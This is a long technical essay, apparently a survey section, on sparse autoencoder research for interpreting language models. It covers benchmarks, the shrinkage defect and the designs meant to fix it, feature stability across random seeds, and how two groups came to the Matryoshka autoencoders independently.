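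The path from *Towards Monosemanticity* to the work on Claude 3 Sonnet easily passes the first two tests, because the later work differs in kind from anything outsiders could do and Anthropic presents it as a continuation. It fails the third because it is a nearly pure case of the common-cause problem. Anthropic had listed dictionary learning as a strategy in 2022, had been running experiments on larger models before the 2023 paper came out, and owned the model and the computers. If only the September paper had existed, the company would very likely have scaled up that version.

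The strongest candidate for the September paper's influence on later research is the work on sparse feature circuits, but that influence is hard to trace. Both projects use the same model, study circuits and check latents against a known task, but they also share the older literature on patching. Researchers were looking for circuits in language models before anyone trained a sparse autoencoder on one. Riggs's help with training makes some influence likely, though it is hard to say what would have been different without it.

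### A common benchmark

The 2023 papers had judged their dictionaries by different tests. Karvonen and colleagues combined eight measures into one suite and applied them to seven autoencoder designs, mainly on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, a public model from Google. Some of the measures resemble one paper's tests more than the other's. For example, a test called RAVEL copies latents from the word "Tokyo" to the word "Paris" and checks whether the model's output now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. This is similar to the patching in the September paper, though the test came from a separate group. Another test extends the professors-and-nurses experiment.

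The measure called loss recovered is the one that Anthropic's paper had used in another form:

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

H_orig is the language model's ordinary prediction error, H* is its error when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the activations, and H₀ is its error when zeros replace them. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. Anthropic's main autoencoder increased the error 21% as much as zeros did, so it scores 0.79, and Nanda's scores 0.92. Even an uninformative replacement can score well above 0. Nanda found that replacing every activation with its average, which carries no information about the text, scores 0.25.

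The choice of measure affects which autoencoder looks best. As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, automated interpretability scores and loss recovered generally improved. But for most designs, larger dictionaries were worse at removing one concept without disturbing others. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that feature splitting is the cause, since a concept spread over many latents is hard to remove by switching off a few. A group that relied on the first two measures would therefore have had more reason to build larger dictionaries than a group that wanted to edit models.

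Later researchers usually studied autoencoders with between 20 and 200 active latents per token, a range they may have adopted without much thought. Karvonen's group partly credits Anthropic's paper with identifying this range as the one with the most interpretable latents. When the group tested up to 1,000 active latents, scores on two of its measures of how well latents separate concepts, including RAVEL, were best above 400. So a range that suited human readers had become the usual range for every other purpose. The effect is small, but it is hard to explain except by the influence of earlier papers.

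### The disappointing results of 2025

On several of the tasks in *SAEBench*, simpler methods beat sparse autoencoders. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Nanda, reported a similar result in March 2025, after trying to use sparse autoencoders to detect harmful intent in requests to a chatbot. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labelled examples to detect one concept in the activations, did better, even on kinds of request that were not in the training data. The team announced that it was making sparse autoencoder research a lower priority. In the same month, Anthropic published its circuit-tracing work. The two laboratories had followed the same line of research since 2023 but drew opposite conclusions about how much more effort it deserved, which suggests that their goals mattered more than either founding paper.

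In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated more than 380,000 sentences with known values for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They used these sentences to compare probes with several kinds of sparse autoencoder, including those released by Samuel Marks's group for Pythia-70M. The probes were considerably better at finding the four concepts, except when two of the concepts almost always occurred together in the training data.

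Most latents responded to only one of the concepts, as both 2023 groups had hoped. But each concept was typically spread over about ten latents, and changing the best latent for one concept often affected other concepts too. What activates a latent is therefore a poor guide to the effect of changing it. Both 2023 groups had tested effects as well as activations, but only on a few chosen latents or a single task, so neither could have seen how common the problem was.

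A probe needs labelled examples, so these results depend on knowing in advance what to look for. Sparse autoencoders can still find concepts that nobody thought to label. In the professors-and-nurses experiment, for example, the researchers did not specify that gender was the problem. By May 2026 researchers were also examining whether the tests could be trusted, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026).

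Neither 2023 paper compared sparse autoencoders with probes. That comparison would have been a more natural extension of the September paper, which ran rival methods on the same activations, although those methods, such as PCA, needed no labels, unlike probes. Anthropic's paper contained a different early warning, the high automated scores in its scrambled-model control. A group that included Lawson and Farnik took up the same problem in a January 2025 paper on sparse autoencoders for randomly initialized transformers. Researchers already had the tools to follow up either lead in 2023.

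### Back to neurons in 2026

Both 2023 groups had turned to sparse autoencoders because neurons seemed uninterpretable. In 2026, several researchers challenged that premise. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026) claims in its title nearly the opposite of Marks and colleagues' finding that it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of a simple behaviour. One possible reason for the disagreement is that Marks's group used "neuron" for any single coordinate of the activations it studied, including coordinates of the residual stream, which may mean nothing individually. Neurons inside an MLP layer are a fairer test because each applies its own nonlinear function.

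In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He estimated that about nine in ten neurons in one open language model have a single main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units. Cammarata had commented on a draft of *Towards Monosemanticity*, in which the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Differences between the models may explain part of this contrast, since Anthropic's 2023 model had only 512 neurons for everything it had learned, and each may have had unusually many jobs.

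In November, Anthropic's researchers reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron seldom contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time. This is a weaker claim than Cammarata's. A neuron could respond to Korean text on one page and academic citations on another without ever doing both at once, as the superposition hypothesis predicts. The result therefore makes neurons more usable but doesn't show that superposition was a mistake.

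Anthropic's version was probably the better starting point for a return to studying neurons. It decomposed the MLP layer's activations, so every latent could be compared with that layer's neurons. Nanda made that comparison in 2023 and was surprised to find that about 92% of his latents were spread over many neurons. But the weights were much more uneven than they would be for random directions, so the neurons were not an arbitrary set of axes. The September paper emphasized the residual stream, so on its own it gave readers less reason to look at neurons again.

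Later groups, however, mostly applied Anthropic's recipe to activations other than the neuron activations it was designed for. Nanda suggested training on an MLP layer's output instead, because his model's 2,048 neurons feed into only 512 output numbers, so three quarters of the directions in the neurons' space have no effect on the rest of the model. Marks and Mueller trained on the outputs, and Bloom and many others trained on the residual stream. Both choices were sensible ways to reduce computation, but individual neurons are not visible in either place. Mixing the two versions may therefore have delayed the return to neurons more than Anthropic's version alone would have, though faster computers and better ways of estimating effects probably also affected the timing.

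Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* of 3 December 2026 set out a larger change in Anthropic's plans. The team is moving away from trying to explain a network completely, which has proved difficult, and towards safety work that could be useful within 18 months. It has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. It is hard to see how either 2023 paper could have brought this change about much sooner, because both groups hoped to take networks apart into understandable pieces, and the team gave up on a complete account only after several years of trying.

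## Later sparse autoencoder designs: do they find the same features?

Researchers who adopted the 2023 recipe also adopted its L1 penalty, and in 2024 several groups tried to fix the same defect in that penalty. Four new designs appeared between April and July. The best of them reconstruct activations about equally well, so they look like duplicates. It is harder to tell whether they also find the same features, because even two autoencoders of the same design learn partly different dictionaries.

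### The defect: shrinkage

In the earlier example, the L1 penalty lowered a latent's activation from 2 to 1.5. More generally, if a feature is present with strength a and its latent has activation c, the part of the loss that depends on c is

(a − c)² + λc

The derivative, −2(a − c) + λ, is zero at c = a − λ/2. With a = 1 and λ = 0.2, the best activation is 0.9 instead of 1. The penalty subtracts the same 0.1 from weaker features, so one with a = 0.2 loses half its activation and one with a = 0.1 drops to zero. Shrinking strong features makes the reconstruction worse without turning any of them off.

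Robert Tibshirani described this effect in statistics in 1996. Wright and Sharkey (2024) brought it to the attention of interpretability researchers in *Fixing Feature Suppression in SAEs*. They connected it with the poor reconstructions that Cunningham's group had reported, and proposed training an autoencoder as usual and then rescaling each latent.

### Four repairs

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, used separate calculations to determine whether a feature is present and how strongly. The first gives a gate score, and the latent is on only if that score is positive. The second uses the same direction, with its own scale and bias, to set the size of the activation. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate scores. An on/off switch provides no gradient for training, so the group added a loss term that rewards gate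 scores from which the dictionary could rebuild the input.

Glen Taggart's *ProLU* (2024) started from a problem with the encoder's bias. A negative bias keeps a latent off when there is only noise, but it also lowers every real activation by the same amount, so the latent can be exactly right at only one strength. Taggart used the bias only to decide whether the latent is on, not to change the size of its activation. This removes one cause of shrinkage, but ProLU keeps the L1 penalty, which is the other cause.

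Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used a TopK design with no penalty. It keeps the k largest scores for each input, sets the rest to zero, and is trained on reconstruction error alone. To test for shrinkage, they froze a trained dictionary and the choice of active latents, then looked for the activation sizes that gave the best reconstruction. In ReLU autoencoders, but not in TopK ones, the best sizes were larger on average than those the encoder had produced.

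In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) gave each latent a threshold θ. Their JumpReLU encoder keeps a score if it is above θ and otherwise sets it to zero. The penalty is λ times the number of active latents, so activations of 5 and 0.5 are penalized equally. This penalty is hard to train on because a small change in θ changes nothing for most inputs. The change does affect the average over many inputs, because some scores lie very close to θ, and the researchers estimated the gradient from those scores.

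JumpReLU and TopK can both remove false positives without shrinking correct activations. Suppose a latent scores 1.0 when its feature is present and 0.3 when the feature is absent, because other features overlap with it. ReLU outputs 1.0 and 0.3, so the second output is a false positive. Adding a bias of −0.3 removes the false positive but also reduces the correct activation to 0.7. JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 outputs 1.0 and 0. TopK does the same if at least k other latents score above 0.3 when the feature is absent and fewer than k score above 1.0 when it is present.

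Three of the designs are even more alike. *Jumping Ahead* notes that a gated encoder with shared directions is mathematically equivalent to a JumpReLU encoder, and ProLU is the special case with no bias besides the threshold. The encoders are therefore duplicates by the standard of proved equivalence, but they are trained differently and may not produce the same dictionary.

### Which groups worked independently

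Taggart posted ProLU on 23 April 2024, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced the gated design on the same forum two days later. Neel Nanda, a co-author, wrote in the comments that his co-authors had turned a blog post into a paper in a two-week sprint, so their work was under way before Taggart's post. Their paper describes Taggart's work as parallel.

Jeffrey Wu of OpenAI, posting as wuthejeff, told Taggart that his team had been doing very similar things by a slightly different route. His colleague Leo Gao wrote under the gated post that OpenAI was pursuing related directions from similar intuitions about shrinking. Both men co-wrote the TopK paper, which came out that June. OpenAI seems to have arrived at the approach independently, but the finished paper is not independent, because by then its researchers had read the other two proposals and compared TopK with them. The team behind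 the gated design released JumpReLU in July and built it openly on all three earlier designs, so JumpReLU is not an independent discovery.

None of the groups needed a new activation function. Gao's group took TopK from *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013), which had tested it on images. In the comments on Taggart's *ProLU*, David Krueger pointed out that a paper he had co-written ten years earlier contained almost the same function. Taggart had not seen that paper and revised the post to credit it. The new part was a way to learn a separate threshold for each latent.

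### Better scores and different directions

The gated design needed about half as many active latents as the standard one for similar reconstruction quality. To test how much of this gain came from correcting shrinkage, the researchers froze the directions of a standard autoencoder and retrained only the scale and bias of each latent. This removed the shrinkage, but most of the gap between the two designs remained, so the gated autoencoder had also learned better directions. Gao's group similarly found that correcting the activation sizes of a ReLU autoencoder closed only part of its gap with TopK.

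The new designs differed much less from one another. *Jumping Ahead* compared three of them, JumpReLU, gated and TopK, on Google's Gemma 2 9B, using dictionaries of 131,000 latents and 8 billion training tokens. JumpReLU reconstructed activations better than the gated design and as well as TopK or slightly better. Five people rated how interpretable 405 latents were without knowing which design each came from, and the three designs scored about the same.

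These scores leave out a lot. Gao's group trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4. It scored 98.2% on loss recovered, the measure inherited from Anthropic's 2023 paper, but GPT-4 running on the reconstructions predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. Gao had raised this problem in the comments on the gated post, where Nanda agreed that the usual baseline was "pretty sketchy". Gao and colleagues also describe an extreme case in which an autoencoder with unlimited latents could give every possible activation its own latent. It would reconstruct perfectly with one active latent at a time but reveal nothing about the model.

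### The geometry behind each encoder

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that designs with similar scores can be suited to different concepts. Ordinary sparse dictionary learning can use any sparse, non-negative activations that describe the data well, but an autoencoder is limited to those its encoder can compute in one step. Training an autoencoder therefore solves two nested problems. The outer problem, minimizing the reconstruction error plus any penalty, is much the same for every design. The inner problem, which restricts the activations to those the encoder can produce, differs between designs.

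For ReLU and TopK, the inner problem is a projection. The encoder computes a vector of scores, v = Wᵀx + b, and then finds the nearest vector in a permitted set S:

z = the π in S that minimizes ‖π − v‖²

ReLU projects the scores onto a set S, which contains all vectors without negative entries. For TopK, the vectors in S must also have at most k non-zero entries. The scores (0.9, −0.4, 0.3) become (0.9, 0, 0.3) under ReLU and (0.9, 0, 0) under TopK with k = 1. JumpReLU combines a ReLU with an on/off step, and that step is a projection onto vectors of zeros and ones.

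The permitted set determines each latent's receptive field, the region of activation space where the latent is active. Whether a ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active depends only on its own score, so its receptive field is a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary. A TopK latent is active only where its score is among the k highest. If we ignore the biases, doubling the input doubles every score and leaves the ranking unchanged, so whether the latent is active depends only on the input's direction. Its receptive field is therefore a set of pyramids with their tips at the origin.

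A latent represents one concept only if its receptive field matches the region where that concept occurs. ReLU and JumpReLU therefore suit concepts that a flat boundary can separate from all the others. TopK suits concepts that lie at different angles. Because it uses the same number of latents for every input, it also suits concepts that all occupy the same number of dimensions.

Earlier interpretability research gives reasons to doubt both conditions. Language models seem to represent the days of the week around a circle, which takes two dimensions, but truth roughly along a single direction. Some features also depend on the activation vector's length. If the argument is right, the gated design and ProLU share the limits of the ReLU autoencoders they improved on, and TopK is the only one of the four that would be expected to miss different concepts.

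Hindupur and colleagues built SpaDE, the Sparsemax Distance Encoder, to show that one can also reason from the data to the design. Each latent has a prototype, which is a point in activation space. The latent's score is minus λ times the squared distance from the input to its prototype. The encoder then projects the scores onto the set of non-negative vectors that sum to one. If λ = 1 and the squared distances to three prototypes are 0.1, 0.3 and 2, the activations are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. If the second squared distance increases to 1.5, the activations become 1, 0 and 0. The number of active latents can therefore vary with the input, and a receptive field can close around a cluster instead of extending indefinitely in one direction.

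### Four experiments

The group trained ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and SpaDE autoencoders on four kinds of data. They measured how well each latent matched a concept by F1, which combines the share of the latent's activations that fall on the concept and the share of the concept's examples that activate the latent. A perfect match scores 1.

The first dataset had clusters of points in a plane, and no straight line could separate some of these clusters from the rest. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on a cluster that a line could separate, but never above 0.5 on one that it could not. TopK did moderately badly on both, although its best latent captured the separable cluster well. SpaDE scored 1 on both.

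The second dataset had five clusters that varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions of a 128-dimensional space. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension, so the 6-dimensional cluster needed a k of 8 and the 126-dimensional one a k above 126. The other three designs used more latents for the higher-dimensional clusters and explained over 80% of the variance in nearly all of them at most settings.

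For the third test, the researchers trained two-layer transformers on sentences from an artificial English-like grammar and treated the parts of speech as the concepts. TopK again needed a different k for each concept. SpaDE's best latents scored 1. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored lower, and their scores peaked at different sparsity levels for different parts of speech. The last test used DINOv2, a public vision model, on photographs from ten classes. SpaDE had the best-matched latents for every class and scored 1 on a few, including French horns and petrol pumps.

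The two synthetic results are convincing because they follow from the shapes of the receptive fields, which more training would not change. The evidence is weaker for large language models. Even the vision test, the largest of the four, used only 200 latents and ten labels. The concepts in all four tests were mutually exclusive, as the group acknowledges. Interpretability researchers adopted sparse autoencoders to separate concepts that occur together, and SpaDE might do worse at this because its activations must sum to a fixed total. SpaDE also did best on the two properties it was designed for, and it sometimes split one cluster into several.

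A ReLU autoencoder may also contain a concept that none of its latents isolates. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) worked out when ReLU latents can separate a concept from everything else. One latent can do so only if the smallest convex region around the concept's examples does not touch the smallest convex region around all other examples. Several latents that must all be active together can each exclude examples on a different side, so they fail only if other examples lie inside the concept's convex region or touch it. They can therefore separate a compact cluster surrounded by other examples, which a single latent cannot do. The theorem shows that suitable latents can exist, but it does not guarantee that training will find them. It suggests that some of what Hindupur's group counted as missing was spread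 over several latents.

### The baseline: random seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on the same layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same text in the same order and changed only the seed, which determines the random numbers training starts from. They then paired the latents of one autoencoder with those of the other to maximize total similarity, once by encoder vector and once by dictionary vector. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of latents were shared. For a dictionary of 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, a larger public model, the figure was 30%.

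Many of the unshared latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87 on an automated test where the average was 0.72. Among nine autoencoders trained with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in one still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Earlier studies had found more agreement across seeds. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) found that their training runs were robust to the seed, and Paulo and Belrose cite this paper among studies in which over 90% of latents were shared. Those studies used smaller dictionaries and ReLU with an L1 penalty. Paulo and Belrose confirmed that such autoencoders agree more across seeds than TopK ones do, even at the same sparsity.

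Comparisons between designs have to allow for this variation between seeds. Suppose that a TopK autoencoder and a JumpReLU one share 58% of their latents. If two TopK autoencoders share 60% and two JumpReLU ones share 70%, changing the design has made little difference beyond what a new seed makes. If design had a real effect, the overlap between designs would be well below the overlap within each. Paulo and Belrose measured only the overlap within designs. Their baseline does not undermine Hindupur's synthetic results, because changing the seed cannot make a flat boundary curve around a cluster. It matters more for the vision results, which are differences of degree.

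The baseline also varies with the design. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) trained autoencoders of several designs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted a latent as unstable if at most 5% of other runs had a similar one. A TopK and a JumpReLU autoencoder each explained 90.2% of the variance in the activations, but 11.8% of the TopK latents were unstable, compared with 3.8% of the JumpReLU ones. The original ReLU design had almost no unstable latents, though it explained less of the variance. Training on more data reduced TopK's instability only up to a point, and about 8% of its latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

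### No single correct dictionary

Patrick Leask and colleagues (2025) argued in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that a language model has no single correct list of features, which would mean that designs can't be ranked by how close they come to one. They found that features change with the size of the dictionary and that latents from one dictionary can be merged into another. They also trained a second autoencoder on the dictionary vectors of the first, and it broke single latents into further parts. A latent for Einstein, for example, split into directions for scientists, Germany and famous people. Cunningham's group had suspected this in 2023, on weaker evidence.

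*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason for some of this. It showed that Llama 3.1 8B represents days, ages, temperatures and colours along smooth curves and surfaces, which the paper calls manifolds. Moving an activation from the centre for Wednesday towards the one for Thursday changed the model's output gradually. An autoencoder can capture such a shape with a few latents that together span the space around it, or with latents that each cover a small part of it. The group mostly found an untidy mixture of the two.

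Two dictionaries can describe the same plane and still have no latents in common by Paulo and Belrose's threshold. If a concept lies on a circle in that plane, three latents pointing at 0, 120 and 240 degrees can reconstruct every point on the circle from non-negative activations. Three latents at 60, 180 and 300 degrees can do the same, with equal error and equal average sparsity. Each latent in the first set is 60 degrees from the nearest latent in the second, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.5, below the threshold for a match.

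Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence that this happens in real autoencoders. Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared with a different seed, but together they spanned much the same lower-dimensional space. The researchers also built artificial data with 80 ordinary features and 20 that all lay in one plane. The ordinary features reappeared in almost every run, while those in the plane reappeared about a quarter of the time. They caution that this may not explain every unstable latent in a language model. Removing unstable latents also did less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

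### When two designs are duplicates

Low overlap between two dictionaries is weak evidence that they reveal different concepts, because they may divide the same space along different axes. Equal reconstruction scores are also weak evidence that the concepts are the same. Bhalla and colleagues make this second point about curved concepts, which an autoencoder can reconstruct accurately while spreading them over many latents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes it more generally in its subtitle, "Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility".

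Gated, TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders are nearly interchangeable for replacing a model's activations with a sparse approximation, but the evidence does not support treating them as interchangeable for discovering concepts that nobody has labelled. There is a theoretical reason to expect TopK to differ from the other two, but it is unclear how much it differs in a large language model, beyond the variation between seeds. Measuring this would require training several seeds of each design on one model, then comparing both the latents and the spaces they span.

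The choice of score may also have affected what later researchers studied. Gao's group promoted TopK largely for its trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, and by 2025 Paulo and Belrose were calling it state of the art. They also used TopK to obtain their 42% and 30% figures. If the field had preferred designs that give the same latents across seeds, it might have kept the L1 penalty for longer despite its shrinkage, and seed dependence would have looked like a smaller problem.

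## Matryoshka sparse autoencoders: two groups, one week apart, then one paper

The sparse autoencoder designs of early 2024 choose their active latents in different ways, but all reward using only a few. This reward causes a fault called feature absorption, which David Chanin and colleagues described in September 2024. That December, two groups published the same remedy under the same name. Noa Nabeshima's *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) came first, and *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs* (2024), by Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask and Neel Nanda, followed about a week later. By the following spring, the two groups had written a joint paper. The flow matching papers and the 2023 autoencoder papers came to be treated as one result mainly because later researchers cited them together, whereas the Matryoshka groups combined their versions themselves.

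### Feature absorption

Suppose a language model represents the word "elephant" as p + c, where p is the direction for "starts with E" and c is the direction for elephants. Both have length one, and they are perpendicular. Ideally, a dictionary would have one latent for p and one for c, and both would be active on this word. But the autoencoder can learn a latent that points along p + c and keep the "starts with E" latent off. The reconstruction is just as good, with one fewer active latent. An L1 penalty would also be lower, because the total activation falls from 2 to √2, or about 1.41.

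The "starts with E" latent now responds to words that start with E, except "elephant", which the elephant latent has absorbed. Someone reading examples of the first latent could easily overlook the gap. This can happen whenever one feature implies another. Larger dictionaries have room for more special cases, so they tend to have more gaps.

Nabeshima found an example in a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one responded to female names and to words such as "she" and "girl". The corresponding latent in a dictionary of 1,000 often did not respond to "Lily" and "Sue", which had their own latents. In still larger dictionaries, the general latent could disappear, leaving only specific ones. This is an extreme form of the feature splitting that Anthropic's team reported in 2023.

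### Nested dictionaries

Both groups' solution was to make the general latents work without help from the specific ones. They put the latents in order and required the first few to reconstruct the activation alone. A larger set that includes those latents must do the same, and so on up to the whole dictionary, like a set of Russian dolls. Bussmann's group used five sizes: 2,304, 4,608, 9,216, 18,432 and 36,864. The loss adds up the errors at all of them:

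L = Σ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + α·L_aux, summed over the five sizes m

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents plus a learned offset, and L_aux is a standard extra term that keeps latents from dying.

Suppose the first 2,304 latents include the "starts with E" latent but not the elephant latent. If the "starts with E" latent stays off on "elephant", the smallest dictionary reconstructs none of p + c, and its squared error is 2 (ignoring the offset and all other latents). If that latent switches on, the error falls to 1. Leaving it off therefore adds error that no later latent can remove.

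The first 2,304 latents affect all five errors and the last 18,432 affect only one, so broadly useful features tend to end up among the first latents. In the trained autoencoder, those 2,304 made up a sixteenth of the dictionary but about two thirds of the latents active on a typical token.

### Differences between the two posts

| | Nabeshima | Bussmann, Leask and Nanda |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 4-layer model trained on children's stories | Gemma 2 2B |
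| Activations studied | attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream | residual stream at layer 8 |
| Latents | about 25,000 | 36,864 |
| Training tokens | 100 million | 500 million |
| Nested sizes | the full dictionary plus nine sizes sampled for each batch | five fixed sizes |
| Order of latents | re-sorted at every batch by contribution to the reconstruction | left to training |
| Sparsity | a logarithmic penalty | BatchTopK |
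| Main tests | artificial data, close reading, comparison with small dictionaries | *SAEBench* measures and a second autoencoder trained on the dictionary |

BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that limits the average number of active latents per token across a batch, so some tokens can use more latents than others.

Sampling the sizes matters because fixed sizes leave some absorption unpenalized. If the "starts with E" and elephant latents are both among the first 2,304, every nested dictionary contains both, and one can absorb the other without penalty. Random sizes will sometimes fall between them. Nabeshima pointed out that this rarely happens when two latents are next to each other in the order, so sampling only partly solves the problem. Bussmann's group acknowledged that sampling might have this advantage but expected fixed sizes to train more stably.

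The two groups also framed their work differently. Nabeshima wanted one dictionary for each place in a model, so that circuits would be easier to trace with Marks and colleagues' method. A circuit might use both a general feature and a specific one, and no single size of standard dictionary would contain both. Bussmann's group was more concerned that sparsity is a poor proxy for interpretability. Besides absorption, they wanted to prevent composition, in which an autoencoder learns a latent for "blue square" instead of separate ones for "blue" and "square". Leask and Bussmann had already worked on composition, splitting a latent for Einstein into more basic parts.

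### What the tests showed

Nabeshima's artificial data had features arranged in a tree, where a child feature could occur only with its parent. In a standard autoencoder, parent latents switched off when their child features were present. The nested version recovered the true pattern in most runs, though sometimes a latent got stuck. In the language model, the activations of one latent in the nested dictionary correlated at 0.98 with those of the general female-words latent from the 300-latent dictionary. The closest match in a standard dictionary of the same size as the nested one responded only to variants of "she". Nabeshima still saw some apparent absorption in the nested dictionary, but less often than in the standard one.

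Bussmann's group measured absorption with Chanin and colleagues' first-letter test. The absorption rate stayed at about 0.03 as the nested dictionary grew, but reached about 0.29 in the larger standard dictionaries. The nested autoencoder was also better at removing one concept without disturbing others.

The other results were less favourable. Both groups found that nesting made reconstruction worse, as expected, because absorption is an efficient way to use fewer active latents. Nabeshima's nested autoencoders often reconstructed only about as well as standard ones 0.4 times their size. Bussmann's group found that at the largest sizes Gemma predicted text about equally well from either kind of reconstruction, and suggested that the nested latents capture more of what the model uses. Their results on sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents can identify a concept, were mixed. Adding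 latents sometimes lowered the score even though the larger dictionary contained the smaller one, and the group did not know why. Automated interpretability scores were between 0.84 and 0.88 for every autoencoder, too close to separate the designs.

### Independence

Bussmann's group wrote that they had worked independently and in parallel, and had chosen the same name. A comment under Nabeshima's post supports this. The commenter, evidently from the other group, was already running nested autoencoders on Gemma, reported a large improvement in absorption, and promised to publish the following week. They offered to collaborate, or at least to avoid duplicating work. Nabeshima suggested a call and wrote that several independent validations seemed valuable, much as Merton had argued.

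Both groups took the name from Matryoshka representation learning, which they both cited. Aditya Kusupati and colleagues introduced that method in 2022 to train a vector so that its first coordinates are useful by themselves. Nabeshima also cited a 2014 paper on nested dropout, an older way to put learned units in order. Bussmann's group credited Tom White with "first planting the seed" of applying Matryoshka representations to sparse autoencoders, so at least one person outside both groups had thought of the combination. Once Chanin's group had named the fault and provided a test for it, the remedy was probably easy to find.

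### The joint paper

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) combined the two projects and appeared at ICML, a major machine learning conference. A coin flip decided the order of the two first authors. Adam Karvonen, who had helped Bussmann's group with *SAEBench*, became an author, and Leask moved to the acknowledgements.

The joint paper took the artificial data, the children's-story model and the female-words example from Nabeshima's work, and the tests on Gemma from Bussmann's. The two groups repeated the Gemma tests at layer 12 with new autoencoders of 65,536 latents. With an average of 40 active latents per token, the nested version had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for standard BatchTopK, and explained 70% of the variance in the activations, compared with 72%. It now did better than standard BatchTopK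 on sparse probing at every sparsity level, but training took about 50% longer.

The merger also settled some of the technical differences. Nabeshima had already lost confidence in re-sorting the latents after rechecking the evidence, and found that reconstruction was slightly better without it. The joint paper compared fixed and sampled sizes on Gemma. Sampling did about as well on most measures but slightly worse on sparse probing and on removing misleading correlations. It could also complicate training on several GPUs, so the group used fixed sizes for the main Gemma experiments.

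This comparison was not a strong test of sampling. It used dictionaries of about 16,000 latents, although the group had found that differences between variants became clearer at 65,000. The measures also came from Bussmann's side of the project. Nabeshima's test of how well a large dictionary preserves the latents of small ones might have ranked the two versions differently. Bussmann and colleagues conceded that their measures might miss some aspects of feature quality.

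### The version for image models

In February 2025, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, a group in Warsaw, published another design called a Matryoshka sparse autoencoder. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* applied it to CLIP, a model that represents images and text in one space. The group wanted a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction than the L1 penalty or TopK gave.

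Their version nests the number of active latents rather than the dictionary. For each input, it reconstructs the activation from the strongest latent, then from the strongest two, four, eight and so on, and adds up the errors. Any latent in the dictionary can be among the strongest, so no fixed group has to reconstruct the activation by itself.

That changes what happens with "elephant". When only one latent is allowed, separate latents for p and c leave an error of at least 1, while a combined latent for p + c leaves none, so the loss at that level rewards absorption. A reader of the December post by Bussmann's group had suggested a related scheme that applied the nesting only to the latents active on a given input. The reply was that this probably would not prevent absorption, because a latent that was already inactive on "elephant" would be left out of the nesting.

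The Warsaw group's main measures were sparsity, reconstruction, how well image labels could still be predicted, and whether similar inputs stayed close together, but not absorption. One version of its autoencoder set 75% of latents to zero and left 0.2% of the variance unexplained, better on both counts than a ReLU autoencoder, which zeroed 65% and left 0.4%. A TopK autoencoder with 256 active latents was sparser, at 90%, but left 1.1% unexplained. The group also identified more than 120 concepts and used some of them to study gender bias in a classifier. Increasing the "bearded" latent, for example, pushed the classifier's predictions towards "male".

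Zaigrajew and colleagues cited both December posts and wrote that the design had been "proposed independently in concurrent work". Their paper came two months after the posts, which makes independence harder to establish, though their different mechanism and motive support it. The designs are not interchangeable for someone who wants to prevent absorption, so by that standard theirs is not a third discovery of the December result. A count based on names or joint citations would probably include it.

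### Which version later work followed

*Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (Peter and Søgaard, 2025) cites both December posts. Peter and Søgaard were concerned about the computation needed to train autoencoders of several sizes, and they compared nested training with pruning a single ordinary autoencoder. Bussmann's group had mentioned a related benefit, that a user can save computation by running only the first part of a nested dictionary.

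Later papers mostly adopted the fixed sizes. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) defines the method by a fixed sequence of dictionary sizes and cites only the joint paper for it. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026) also follows the December idea, including its emphasis on absorption, although its data are neither text nor images. A reader of the post by Bussmann's group had mentioned testing the method on recommender systems, which may be how the method reached that field.

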